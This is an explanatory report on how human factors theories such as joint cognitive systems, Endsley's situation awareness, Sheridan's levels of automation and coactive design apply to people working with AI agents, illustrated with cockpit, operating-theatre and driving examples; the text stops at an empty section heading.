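# Joint cognitive systems and situation awareness in the analysis of human interaction with AI

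## What changes for human factors when the interface can act on its own?

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the science of fitting tools, tasks and systems to human abilities and limits. Its researchers study people such as pilots, nurses and office workers, and use the results to redesign cockpits, infusion pumps and web forms. For most of the field's history, the machines followed rules that designers had written in advance. AI systems now choose some of their own steps. Researchers who analyse how people work with these systems have turned to two older theories, joint cognitive systems and situation awareness.

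Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed joint cognitive systems theory, which treats people and machines as one unit that keeps control of a situation to reach goals. Analysts who use it look first at how well the whole unit performs. Situation awareness theory, which Mica Endsley set out in 1995, concerns what a person perceives, understands and expects. A pilot who reads the altimeter, realises that the aircraft is too low and foresees hitting the hill ahead is doing all three.

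Xu (2021), in *User Centered Design (VI)*, combined the theories of joint cognitive systems and situation awareness with the theory of software agents to propose a framework for interaction with AI. Wei Xu, a human factors researcher at Zhejiang University in China, has developed the framework further with Zaifeng Gao and other colleagues. The group's overview, *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026), lists this human-AI joint cognitive systems framework among its main theoretical contributions. The question throughout this report is what these frameworks help an analyst see in an AI interface and what they miss.

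### How analysts study an ordinary interface

Until the Second World War, people mostly had to adapt to machines, and good performance came from training and skill. After the war, designers began to adapt machines to people (Xu, *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, 2025). Research methods changed too. For the mechanical era, *New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science* (Xu, Gao and Ge, 2024) lists studies of physical work and of how long each action takes. For the computer era, it lists reaction times, error rates, users' own ratings and usability tests.

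At a cash machine, the customer presses a button, the screen changes, and the customer presses another. An analyst can watch twenty people withdraw money, count how many succeed, time them, note the wrong presses and ask each person for a rating. If several of them leave their card behind, the designer can make the machine return the card before it pays out, then test again to see whether that helped. Analysts can also predict how long a practised user will need without testing anyone, using models such as GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules), which break a task into keystrokes, glances and mental steps.

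All this works because the same press brings the same response and nothing happens until the customer presses. In the 2021 paper, Xu calls this a stimulus-response relation and objects that GOMS-type models treat the machine only as a tool.

### Tool, automated system, agent

A pocket calculator is a tool that does nothing until someone presses a key, and then does one thing. A washing machine is an automated system. Its owner picks a programme, and the machine fills, heats, turns and drains unattended, in an order its designers fixed. An agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own actions. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) describes an imagined digital assistant that detects an email accepting its owner's conference paper, interrupts to pass on the news, and then, without prompting, looks into travel and summarises the cheapest and most convenient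 options.

The two computer scientists admitted that the field had no agreed definition of an agent, and they worried that the word might decay into noise. They therefore offered a "weak" notion that they expected few people to dispute. On this notion an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
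- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- **Pro-activeness:** it does more than respond, and takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

Each property comes in degrees, so borderline cases are common. A washing machine can run unattended and react to the weight of the load by adjusting the water, but it never starts anything in pursuit of a goal. A coding agent, software that writes and changes programs for a developer, has all four properties. Given a description of a task, it can plan an approach, explore the existing code, run commands and change several files, as Park, Arvi and colleagues describe in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). Its social ability differs from what the 1995 definition suggests, since developers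 mostly instruct it in ordinary language.

Some AI researchers use "agent" in a stronger sense, which Wooldridge and Jennings explain as a system designed or described in terms that usually apply to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is described as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want current. The description is consistent but useless, because everyone already has a simpler account of how a switch works. Talk of beliefs and goals becomes useful when a system is so complex that nobody could in practice predict its behaviour from its mechanism. Most users of an AI system are in that position, and we will return to this idea when discussing what human factors researchers call a mental model.

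The difference between automation and agency matters most in situations that nobody planned for. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* that an autonomous system can analyse an unexpected situation and find a solution outside its preset limits, which earlier automation could not do. This claim is about capability and does not address how much freedom the people in charge give the system on a given day.

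### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for that freedom comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people steer submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how the job changes as a computer takes over parts of it. The scale's ten levels run from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. The wording here condenses the version that Gao and colleagues print.

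| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
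| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

A route planner that shows three ways home works at level 3, and a phone that installs an update at midnight unless its owner cancels works at level 6. Up to level 6, the levels differ in who chooses and who approves. From level 7 to level 9, the computer always acts, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out. A designer can therefore move a system from level 9 to level 7 without reducing its power to act.

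O'Neill and colleagues, whose grouping Gao's team adopts, classify levels 1 to 4 as no autonomy, levels 5 and 6 as partial autonomy, and levels 7 and up as high autonomy. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the single scale because, he argues, it assumes that more automation must mean less human involvement. He considers it dangerous as a guide to design. He treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so a product can have plenty of both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer still picks the subject and the moment.

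The scale also works poorly for rating a coding agent as a whole. Within ten minutes the same agent may edit files unasked (level 7), wait for approval before it deletes a database (level 5) and propose three designs for the developer to choose from (level 3). A single number would hide the differences a developer most needs to know about. The scale still works well for rating one action at a time.

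### The person as supervisor

Somewhere in the middle of the scale, the person's job becomes what Sheridan called supervisory control, in which they plan, instruct, monitor and correct a machine that does the work. Park and colleagues summarise his account in five stages. An example of this work is an operator who wants an underwater arm to remove a row of nuts.

1. **Plan.** The operator works out what the arm can do, then sets the goal, the limits and the overall strategy, such as the order of the nuts and the greatest force to apply.
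2. **Teach.** The operator turns the plan into instructions that the computer can carry out.
3. **Monitor.** While the arm works, the operator watches the camera picture and judges whether the job is going as intended.
4. **Intervene.** A nut jams. The operator revises the instructions or takes over the arm by hand.
5. **Learn.** When the job is done, the operator reflects on what happened (corroded nuts need more force, say) and uses it in the next plan.

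Two loops connect the stages. The shorter one runs from intervening back to teaching and may repeat many times within one job. The longer one runs through learning back to planning and carries experience from one job to the next. Effort can therefore shift between stages. For example, a vague instruction saves a minute of teaching but may add ten minutes of monitoring.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The operator is responsible for the whole system, which barely needs an operator under normal conditions.

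Sheridan had in mind machines like autopilots and industrial robots, which mostly carried out goals or instructions that people had specified. Park and colleagues doubted that his five stages would cover coding agents, which have far more control over how they do a task. After watching 19 experienced developers work, they revised the stages into seven, including waiting for the agent and reviewing its output. They kept the central idea that each stage affects the work in the others.

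Supervisors depend on their mental model of a system and their trust in it. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works and what it will do. The owner of a washing machine needs only a crude one, such as knowing that a long hum means spinning and that the door will open soon. An operator needs a workable mental model to plan, because planning means predicting what the machine will do with an instruction. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is on the task at hand. People who trust the machine too much accept bad work, and people who trust it too little redo the work themselves and gain nothing from it.

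The words "on the task at hand" matter in this definition because an agent's reliability can vary from task to task. A coding agent may be dependable at renaming a function across forty files and poor at finding a fault that appears only under heavy load. A developer who trusts it equally for both jobs will misjudge it on at least one.

Operators' understanding of an automated system and their trust in it can fail together. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket after its satellite positioning failed and the autopilot kept steering by an estimated position. The officers took the plotted course for the true one, although nearby boats, lights on the shore and the colour of the water suggested that something was wrong. The crew discovered the failure only when the ship hit the bottom. Their understanding of the system did not allow for a position display that looked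 normal but was wrong, and they trusted the display because it had been right on earlier voyages.

### What Xu means by intelligent interaction

Xu (2021) uses the term intelligent human-computer interaction for interaction between people and AI-based systems that contain one or more agents, and distinguishes three forms. The AI may be only in the system behind the interface, as when an online shop recommends products on a plain web page. It may be only in the interface, as when a voice interface interprets spoken requests to a traditional database. Or it may be in both, as when a customer talks to the recommendation system. The term therefore covers both a list of suggested books and a self-driving car, but the claims that go with it fit the car much better.

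Xu and colleagues list many ways that interacting with AI differs from older kinds of interaction, including eight in the 2021 paper alone. Three of these differences directly affect the methods that worked for the cash machine.

The machine's behaviour may surprise people. Xu's 2025 chapter contrasts washing machines and lifts, whose output is fixed by rules, with AI systems, whose output can vary and carry bias. Xu and colleagues add that existing software testing methods take too little account of this behaviour. Two people who type the same request may get different results, so a test with twenty users no longer covers what the next user will see. The analyst has to sample the machine's behaviour as well as the users'. Older automation also surprised people, including the officers of the Royal Majesty, but an investigator could trace that surprise to a rule somebody had written. A system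 that has learned its behaviour from data may have no such rule.

When the interface can act on its own, either side can start something, whereas in older interaction only the person could. Xu expects AI systems to start tasks based on the user's activity, apparent intent and surrounding conditions, much as the imaginary travel assistant did in 1995. Analysts then have new things to measure, such as whether an interruption came at a good moment or whether the person knew that the machine had started anything. Xu adds that people should keep the authority to make the final decision.

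The machine also models its user. It may estimate attention, emotion or intention from sensors and past behaviour, and adapt to the estimate. Some of this is already common. The 2021 paper cites work on touchscreens, where a finger is too broad for the target. The software infers the intended input by Bayesian reasoning, weighing the blurred touch against what this user is likely to want. The paper also cites a system that predicts a driver's lane change from head movements and the car's lane position and motion. Such guesses introduce a kind of error that the cash-machine study had no category for. When a phone "corrects" an unusual surname into a common noun, the user has made no slip, and the software has worked as designed.

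Xu's 2021 paper acknowledges that AI systems had not yet achieved many of the listed features, and the 2025 chapter still says that current technology cannot fully deliver them. The features have also arrived unevenly. Coding agents, for example, now choose their own steps over long tasks, but they work out what a developer wants mainly from written instructions and the code, without the physiological sensing that is prominent in Xu's account. The contrasts are best read as expectations to check against each product.

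Traditional human factors work concentrated on designing the interface between two separate parts, the person and the machine. Xu argues that if both can perceive, infer and act, performance depends on how well they cooperate in a changing situation, so analysts should change their method and study the two as one system.

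## What is gained by treating person and machine as one system?

Xu's proposal to study person and machine as one system has a precedent in cognitive systems engineering, which Erik Hollnagel and David Woods introduced in a 1983 paper. Woods was then working on control-room displays at Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer. Four years earlier, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had partly melted down while its operators misunderstood what was happening inside it, and existing theories of safety could not explain how trained people had become so confused. Hollnagel and Woods expanded their approach in two books, both titled *Joint Cognitive Systems*, published in 2005 and 2006.

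### What makes a system cognitive

*Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999; first published 1983) defines a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan its actions and change them. A pilot fits this definition, but a thermostat does not, because it switches the heating at a set temperature and has no plan to change. A pilot and an autopilot working together also fit, and they form a joint cognitive system. An analyst can ask how well the two adapt together without first settling whether the autopilot thinks.

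The 1983 paper still made some claims about inner workings. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, quote its description of intelligent behaviour as "based on symbol manipulation", a common account of thinking in the psychology and AI of the time. The later books put control at the centre. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, explain that the 2005 book defines a joint cognitive system by its functions and its "anti-entropic ends", meaning that it maintains order despite disturbances. An analyst studying a cockpit then asks whether pilots and automation together keep the aircraft on course and bring it back when something pushes it off. The analyst can ask the same question about an AI system that learned its behaviour from data, even if nobody can say what goes on inside it.

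Hollnagel and Woods also pointed out that whenever someone operates a machine, the operator has a model of the machine and the machine contains an image of the operator. A cash machine's design implies a customer who reads the prompts, answers within half a minute and wants the card back, though its designers may never have written this down. Designers should match the image to how customers actually think, but Hollnagel and Woods complained that they usually matched it only to physical functions, such as reach. The image is easier to notice in AI systems that estimate a user's intentions, because it changes during use.

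### Why not divide the work between two boxes?

The older method was to list the jobs and divide them between people and machines. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts asked which functions each should perform. His successors nicknamed the resulting lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

To explain what goes wrong, Hollnagel and Dekker treat the machine as a finite automaton, a formal device with sets of inputs, outputs and internal states, and two rules. If the machine is in state *s* and receives input *i*, λ(*s*, *i*) gives its next state and δ(*s*, *i*) gives its output. An engineer who knows both rules, the starting state and the sequence of inputs can work out everything the machine will do. But a person supplying the inputs chooses each one partly by looking at the previous output, so predicting the sequence would require rules for the person as well.

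Designers often get around this by offering a fixed menu of answers, which makes the user behave like an automaton too. But people interpret a display differently in different circumstances. Sooner or later someone gives an input that the machine cannot recognise, and it does nothing or returns to a default state. Or the machine misinterprets the input and enters a state that nobody expected. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that the automaton analogy is useless even for describing the machine when a person is using it. That goes too far, since an engineer can still use the rules to predict what the machine will do with any given input, though not which inputs it will get.

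Dividing jobs between person and machine also encourages the belief that a machine can take over one job and leave the rest unchanged. Critics call this belief the substitution myth. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that substitution works only when the parts do not interact or wear appreciably. For example, a new bulb can replace an old one in a lamp because the other parts work as before.

In 1996, Richard Cook and Woods documented what happened when operating theatres received new equipment for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs during surgery. The teams needed an elaborate set-up before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, whereas a successful substitution would have let the anaesthetists read the same pressures from a different screen. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel,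 zeroed the pressure sensors mechanically and electronically, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called up that window. Staff came to call this display the "normal" screen, although they had to create it again every time.

Hollnagel and Dekker use the case to show that designers cannot fully foresee how people will work, but it illustrates the substitution myth equally well. The equipment created a new job that the staff had to do before surgery. A comparison of the old and new monitors during surgery would have missed it.

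Some designers try to make the list flexible, so that the computer takes over more tasks when the operator is busy. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues report in *Coactive Design* (2014) that, after years of work on such schemes, they found it hard to decide what to hand over and when, and harder to predict how a change would affect everything else. They count supervisory control as an allocation approach because it also starts by assigning tasks. Allocation determines who does each task, but not how the parties coordinate when one task depends on another.

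### The control cycle and its four modes

Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model describes control as a cycle, an idea he based on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of perception. Suppose a car pulls to the left on an open road. The driver thinks a crosswind is the cause and steers right. The car's response and any change in the wind then provide feedback, which confirms or changes the driver's understanding. If the pull continues on a sheltered stretch, the driver may suspect a flat tyre instead and stop. Understanding also guides what the driver looks for. A driver who blames the wind will expect another push at the next gap in the trees and grip the wheel before it comes.

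The quality of control varies, and Hollnagel distinguishes four modes. The table condenses the criteria that Woltjer and colleagues took from the 2005 book.

| Mode | Goals | Time that seems available | Evaluation of results | Basis for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | One | Too little | Rudimentary | Close to random |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just enough | Concrete | Habit or association |
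| Tactical | Several, but limited | Enough | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Strategic | Several | Plenty | Elaborate | Models and predictions |

A driver heading for an unfamiliar airport may start in strategic mode, choosing a route that avoids rush-hour traffic. On the way, the driver is in tactical mode while following the navigation system and the rules of the road. If the navigation fails, the driver may switch to opportunistic mode and follow whichever sign or taxi looks promising. A driver who then spots the exit too late and swerves across two lanes is in scrambled mode.

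Hollnagel considers how much time people feel they have to be a main influence on their control mode. A wrong action uses up time and leaves the goal further away, so the operator feels more rushed and controls the situation less well. A correct action has the opposite effect. How much time there seems to be also depends on the actual time available, the speed of the process, the operator's competence, the interface and organisational support.

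In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues report what they consider the first independent test of the model. Hollnagel had proposed that people usually move through the model's modes in order, without skipping any. Twenty-four teams of four ran a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each member was responsible for one region and had to keep pressures within limits while demand changed without warning. One researcher then assigned each minute of video to a mode.

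Of the 280 changes of mode, 275 were between neighbouring modes, and no team moved directly between strategic and scrambled control. This fits Hollnagel's proposal, but the coding may explain part of the result. The modes are steps on a scale of how far ahead people plan, so a team whose planning deteriorates gradually will pass through the neighbouring categories almost by definition. Stanton's team acknowledged that the categories might explain the missing jumps. A second researcher checked only three of the 24 tapes, though the two sets of codes agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.79).

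The comparison between working conditions is more useful to a designer. Twelve teams sat together and twelve worked in separate rooms, linked by video and telephone. In each group, six teams used a three-dimensional picture of the pipes and six used an abstract polygon whose shape showed the state of the network. Teams that sat together spent more time in tactical control than the separated teams with the polygon, and less time in scrambled control than the separated teams with the picture. The polygon should have freed time for planning, but separated teams mostly used that time to work alone. Each condition had only six teams, and three-quarters of the participants were students, so the finding may not apply to experienced control-room staff.

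### Four layers of control

People usually control several things at once, so Hollnagel's Extended Control Model has control cycles, usually four, that run at the same time. The airliner examples below follow Woltjer and colleagues, and the car examples apply the same idea.

| Layer | In an airliner | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Choose where to land and weigh the alternatives | Decide where to go and by when |
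| Monitoring | Check the flight path, weather and fuel, and revise the plan | Check the route, traffic and fuel |
| Regulating | Set the speed, heading and flaps that the plan requires | Choose a speed, a lane and a gap to the car ahead |
| Tracking | Move the controls and watch the response | Steer and use the pedals |

Goals pass down the layers and feedback passes up. A driver who is late (targeting) picks a faster road (monitoring), drives faster on it (regulating) and presses the accelerator (tracking). If the tyres slip, the driver slows down and may have to accept being late.

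The layers also help describe how automation changes a job. Cruise control takes over tracking the speed, but the driver still chooses it and now has to notice whether cruise control is on.

In one experiment, Woltjer's team used the layers to analyse airline crews approaching an airport in a Boeing 747 simulator. Wind forced the crews to abandon the landing, the autopilot stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike knocked out one engine and damaged two more. Three industry experts scored each crew by the share of expected actions it carried out. The team then analysed nine high- or low-scoring crews in detail.

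The crew that handled the engines best scored 71%. It assessed the problem, acted, assessed again and finished with a summary. Another crew scored 14% after acting at once with little assessment and turning back towards the runway early, which left it short of time. A third crew discussed the engines at length without acting and scored 29%. In general, crews did better when they moved regularly between the layers, so that a decision led to action and an instrument reading could change the plan.

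In the other experiment, crews in a simulated Airbus A330 left Amsterdam and had to deal with an overheating engine, a lightning strike and a storm approaching the airport. The crews that diverted to Brussels without first trying to land at Amsterdam gathered information early and thought about the whole flight. Most of those that returned to Amsterdam either got stuck on immediate problems such as the engines or made quick decisions with little information.

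The researchers present the match between their analysis and the experts' scores as support for Hollnagel's models, but some of that match comes from overlap between the two measures. The experts gave points for reviewing the aircraft's status and discussing the options, and thorough evaluation is also one of the criteria for tactical and strategic control. In the Amsterdam scenario, one of the six items in the anticipation score was not landing at Amsterdam. The researchers ran no statistical tests because they did not consider the two measures comparable. Their detailed accounts of how particular crews lost time are more convincing than the overall match.

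### How much variety does control need?

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, explains why a controller needs a range of responses. Variety here means the number of different states or responses something has. Suppose that twelve kinds of disturbance can affect a process, that the controller has three responses, and that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different results. Each result can then come from at most three disturbances, one for each response, so the twelve disturbances must lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different results. If only one result is acceptable, three responses are too few.

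A designer can close the gap between the disturbances a system faces and the responses it has by adding responses or removing disturbances. A car company that allows automatic steering only on motorways removes pedestrians, junctions and parked cars from what the system must handle. A company that wants its system to work in towns must give the car more responses or rely on the driver's.

In cognitive systems engineering, the law is a reason to preserve people's ability to vary what they do. Hollnagel and Dekker complain that human factors has usually treated this variability as a weakness to remove with training, procedures and automation. They think the variability makes up for the gap between the work designers imagined and the work people actually face. The "normal" screen in the operating theatres was an example.

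The design of the Boeing 737 MAX introduced a new disturbance without giving pilots new ways to respond. Boeing added software that could push the nose down, and insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no new training. Pilots did not know the software existed, and two of the aircraft crashed. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that Boeing denied pilots the chance to extend their abilities to handle the surprise.

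Hollnagel and Lind argued that some technological systems had become so complex that neither control theory nor human factors could offer workable ways to control them. They hoped to combine the older disciplines with systems theory, cybernetics or AI. Ashby's law sets a minimum for the number of responses a controller needs, but it does not help anyone find the right one in time. A driver and a car can use their combined responses only if they can coordinate.

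### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design to help engineers build that coordination into robots. They define capacity as the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a party needs to do an activity alone. A party that lacks some of that capacity depends on something else to supply it. Interdependence describes the complementary relationships that the parties use to manage these dependencies in a joint activity. The idea of joint activity comes from research on how people talk and work together.

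Some dependencies are hard, meaning the activity cannot go ahead unless they are met, while meeting soft ones may make it go better. If a robot sent to fetch a drink cannot open the refrigerator, it has a hard dependency on someone who can. If it can open the door but sometimes picks the wrong can, it has a soft dependency on a person who can point out the right one.

Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog gets help finding the way, but now needs a means of controlling where the dog goes. Similarly, the monitor in the operating theatres created a need for someone to set it up.

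Coactive design turns these relationships into three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state, and about the other's knowledge of the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, for example by giving an instruction, a warning or a correction.

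Designers use an interdependence analysis table to identify the specific requirements. They break the activity into subtasks and list the capacities each one needs. They then assume that one party performs the subtask and rate whether it can do all of it reliably, can do all of it but not reliably, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it. They also rate whether the other party can help, and whether that help would improve efficiency, improve reliability or be essential. They then swap the roles and repeat the ratings. Wherever help is possible or essential, they work out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct.

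The simplified table below applies the method to a driver and a basic lane-keeping system, which steers between painted lines and does nothing else.

| Subtask | Car performs, driver supports | Driver performs, car supports | What the pair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the lane | Car is unreliable on worn or snow-covered lines; driver can improve reliability | Driver is less reliable when tired; car can warn of drifting | Observability: a display shows whether the car has found the lines |
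| Steer along the lane | Car is unreliable in sharp bends; driver can improve reliability | Driver can do it all when attentive; car can reduce effort | Predictability: the driver knows which bends are too sharp for the car |
| Leave the lane to avoid an obstacle | Car cannot do it | Driver can do it; car cannot help and may steer back | Directability: a light turn of the wheel overrides the car |
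| Notice that the driver is not attending | Car is unreliable, since a hand on the wheel proves little; driver cannot help | Driver is a poor judge of this; car can improve reliability with an alert | Observability: the car can sense the driver's hands or gaze |

The car has a hard dependency on the driver to avoid obstacles, because the driver has to do this. An alert driver has only a soft dependency on the car's drift warnings and could manage without them. The table also produces a different requirement for each part of the job, but it depends on the designers' ratings. A team that thinks its car handles sharp bends well will not ask how the driver can tell when it is handling one badly.

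Johnson's team applied coactive design in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US government competition to develop robots for disaster recovery. Twenty-six teams from eight countries competed in three tasks. The teams differed in their programmers, software and design methods, so the results cannot show how much coactive design contributed.

### Where does the system end, and what does the theory predict?

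An analyst who treats person and machine as one system must still decide what else belongs in it. Suppose a car's lane-keeping fails because the painted lines have worn away. If the system consists of the driver and the car, the worn paint is a disturbance, and the remedy may be a better camera or a warning. If it also includes the road authority, the worn paint is a maintenance failure, and the remedy is new paint. Woltjer's team defined the system as the two pilots, the automation and the aircraft's technical systems. They left out air traffic controllers, although crews relied on them for weather reports and directions.

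Defenders of the approach reply that functions define the system, so analysts should set its boundary according to the function they want to explain. A study of how a car stays in its lane from one second to the next needs to cover only the driver and the car, but a study of why cars in one county keep leaving their lanes has to look beyond them. The rule is reasonable, but two analysts can still choose different functions and blame different parties for the same accident. An accident report should therefore explain its choice of boundary.

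Lack of precision is a more serious weakness. A GOMS model predicts task time in seconds, while Hollnagel's models mostly predict patterns, such as the order of the control modes. Hollnagel did assign a range of failure probabilities to each mode in his 1998 Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, but he later called the method obsolete.

The models are also easy to adjust, and an analyst who can change the categories after seeing the data will usually find a pattern. Hollnagel and Woods wrote in 2005 that having several layers was crucial but the exact number was not. Woltjer's team tried three layers and five before settling on four, and later divided the planning activities into short-term and long-term ones because this gave more meaningful results.

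Woltjer and colleagues say the models are meant to describe and explain. An expert's checklist records whether a crew did what somebody expected, while the models' layers help show how the crew came to do it or not. The researchers say analysts have to adapt the layers to each kind of work, which takes considerable knowledge of that work. Hollnagel and Dekker add that working conditions are never fully stable or predictable, so no designer can list every way people will interpret a display.

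These points justify detailed studies of real work, but firmer tests are also possible. Researchers could fix the categories in advance, code only the first few minutes after the lightning strike, and predict which crews would divert. With the categories fixed, they could not explain away a failed prediction by adding another layer.

The claim that a well-designed partnership outperforms its members raises a similar problem. *Joint Human-AI Systems*, a research programme at Ohio State, where Woods is an emeritus professor, presents it as a lesson of experience and offers no data. The qualifier "well-designed" also makes the claim hard to disprove, since anyone can call a pair that performs worse than its members badly designed. Woods's later experiments with nurses are a better test because they measure the nurses and the machine separately and together.

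The theory also explains little about what any one person in the system knows at a given moment. An analyst can conclude that a cockpit has lost control without finding out which pilot misunderstood what. Hollnagel and Woods intended this, and offered their models as an alternative to concepts such as mental workload and situation awareness, which Dekker and Hollnagel later criticized directly.

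## How is situation awareness defined, measured and disputed?

An analyst who wants to find out which pilot misunderstood what needs an account of what each person knew at the time, which situation awareness theory provides. Interest in the theory grew partly from the complaints of military crews flying F-15 and F-16 fighters, who said they lacked "situational awareness" as automation took over more of their tasks and screens replaced more of the view outside. The term hardly appeared in print before the late 1980s, according to *State-of-Science*, a review of the research, and its use then rose steeply.

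Researchers adopted the term "situation awareness" before they agreed on its meaning. *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (Gilson, Garland and Koonce) collects the papers from a 1993 conference. There, Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, listed the definitions then in use, which ranged from a pilot's knowledge of the surroundings in light of the mission to a "sixth sense". Most later articles use Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation (level 1), understanding what they mean (level 2) and projecting what they will do in the near future (level 3).

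### How the three levels work

On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were approaching Miami when the light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down stayed dark. They levelled off at 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and tried to work out whether the wheel or the bulb had failed. The autopilot stopped holding altitude, and the aircraft descended gradually into the Everglades. The altimeters showed the descent and a chime sounded in the cockpit, but the crew did not react in time.

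In Endsley's terms, the crew failed at level 1 because they did not take in the altimeter reading. Without it, they could not understand that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude (level 2) or foresee the crash (level 3).

Endsley's 1995 model explains such failures through the limits of attention and memory. People notice some features of a scene, such as movement or a loud noise, with little effort, and these influence where they look next. They have to attend to most other things one or a few at a time. Someone absorbed in a faulty light may look at an altimeter and still not take in the reading.

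After noticing something, people have to combine it with what they already know. Beginners do much of this in working memory, which holds the few items a person is thinking about. A trainee controller who tries to work out where six aircraft will be in five minutes soon has too much to keep in mind. An experienced controller relies more on long-term memory, which holds typical traffic patterns and mental models of how aircraft climb and turn. By recognising a familiar pattern, the controller can understand the situation and anticipate what usually happens next with little calculation.

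People also use mental models to fill gaps in what they know. A controller who has not checked a jet's speed will assume the usual one. This saves effort, but the controller may not notice that the speed was a guess.

People alternate between goal-driven processing, in which their current goal determines what they look for, and data-driven processing, in which something in the environment catches their attention and may change that goal. The crew of flight 401 were trying to explain the dark light, and the chime should have brought them back to flying the aircraft. But a pilot who responded to every signal would never finish a checklist.

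The levels do not have to occur in strict order. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* that the higher levels also direct the lower ones. For example, a controller who expects two aircraft to come too close will check their altitudes again.

Endsley distinguishes situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process of reaching it. She also separates awareness from decisions. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) explains that good decision-makers can choose badly if their picture of the situation is wrong, and that people with a perfect picture can choose badly because of poor training. An investigator who finds a bad decision therefore has to find out which of these caused it.

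### The perceptual cycle

Psychologists Kip Smith and Peter Hancock thought that defining situation awareness as either knowledge or process was a false choice. *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness* (Smith and Hancock, 1995) builds on Neisser's perceptual cycle, which also influenced Hollnagel's model of control. In this cycle, information from the environment changes what a person knows, and that knowledge directs what the person does next. The action samples the environment or alters it, which produces new information.

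Smith and Hancock locate awareness in an invariant, whatever stays constant as the cycle repeats. The invariant links the information available, the knowledge needed to judge it and the action to take. A skilled controller can handle traffic in an arrangement that has never occurred before, so the skill cannot consist of knowledge about one arrangement.

Their example for air traffic control, in the volume that Gilson and colleagues edited, is a "risk space". In its simplest form, this is a graph that plots the distance between two aircraft against their relative velocity. Pairs that are far apart with a low relative velocity fall in a region where the controller can let them proceed. Closer or faster pairs fall in a region where the controller must act, and in the most dangerous region the pilots must take evasive action. As a pair flies, it traces a path across the graph that the controller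 can use to anticipate trouble.

Suppose two airliners are flying level at the same height, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute. One is flying east, 40 miles from the point where their routes cross, and the other is flying north, 44 miles from it. They are about 59 miles apart. The two-axis graph cannot show whether they are in danger, because other pairs with the same separation and relative speed would miss each other by 30 miles. Smith and Hancock acknowledged that many more factors define the full risk space, and they did not claim that controllers have such a graph in their heads.

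Smith and Hancock's account differs from Endsley's most clearly when an air traffic controller is "losing the picture", as controllers put it. Experienced controllers often realise that their knowledge of the traffic is no longer good enough. They therefore argue that the ability to build the picture must include the ability to judge it. An analyst who counts what the controller gets right at one moment would miss this ability. Watching which aircraft the controller checks, and when, would reveal more.

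Smith and Hancock also argue that the task must come from outside the person's current wishes. If people could choose their goals as they went along, whatever they noticed would count as what they needed to notice, and their awareness would always be perfect. An authority, such as the rules on separating aircraft, must set the standard first. Smith and Hancock also deny situation awareness to someone who could do the task but is not pursuing its goal. By that test, an off-duty controller looking at the screen has no situation awareness, even if she could describe the traffic accurately.

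The theories differ less than one would expect from the arguments about them. Endsley's model includes a loop in which awareness leads to a decision, the decision to an action, and the action to a changed environment. Jonas Lundberg redrew this loop as a circle, and Gao and colleagues show that the redrawn version closely resembles the perceptual cycle. The main practical difference is whether an analyst tests what a person knows at one moment or studies how the person keeps that knowledge up to date.

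### What does a controller need to know?

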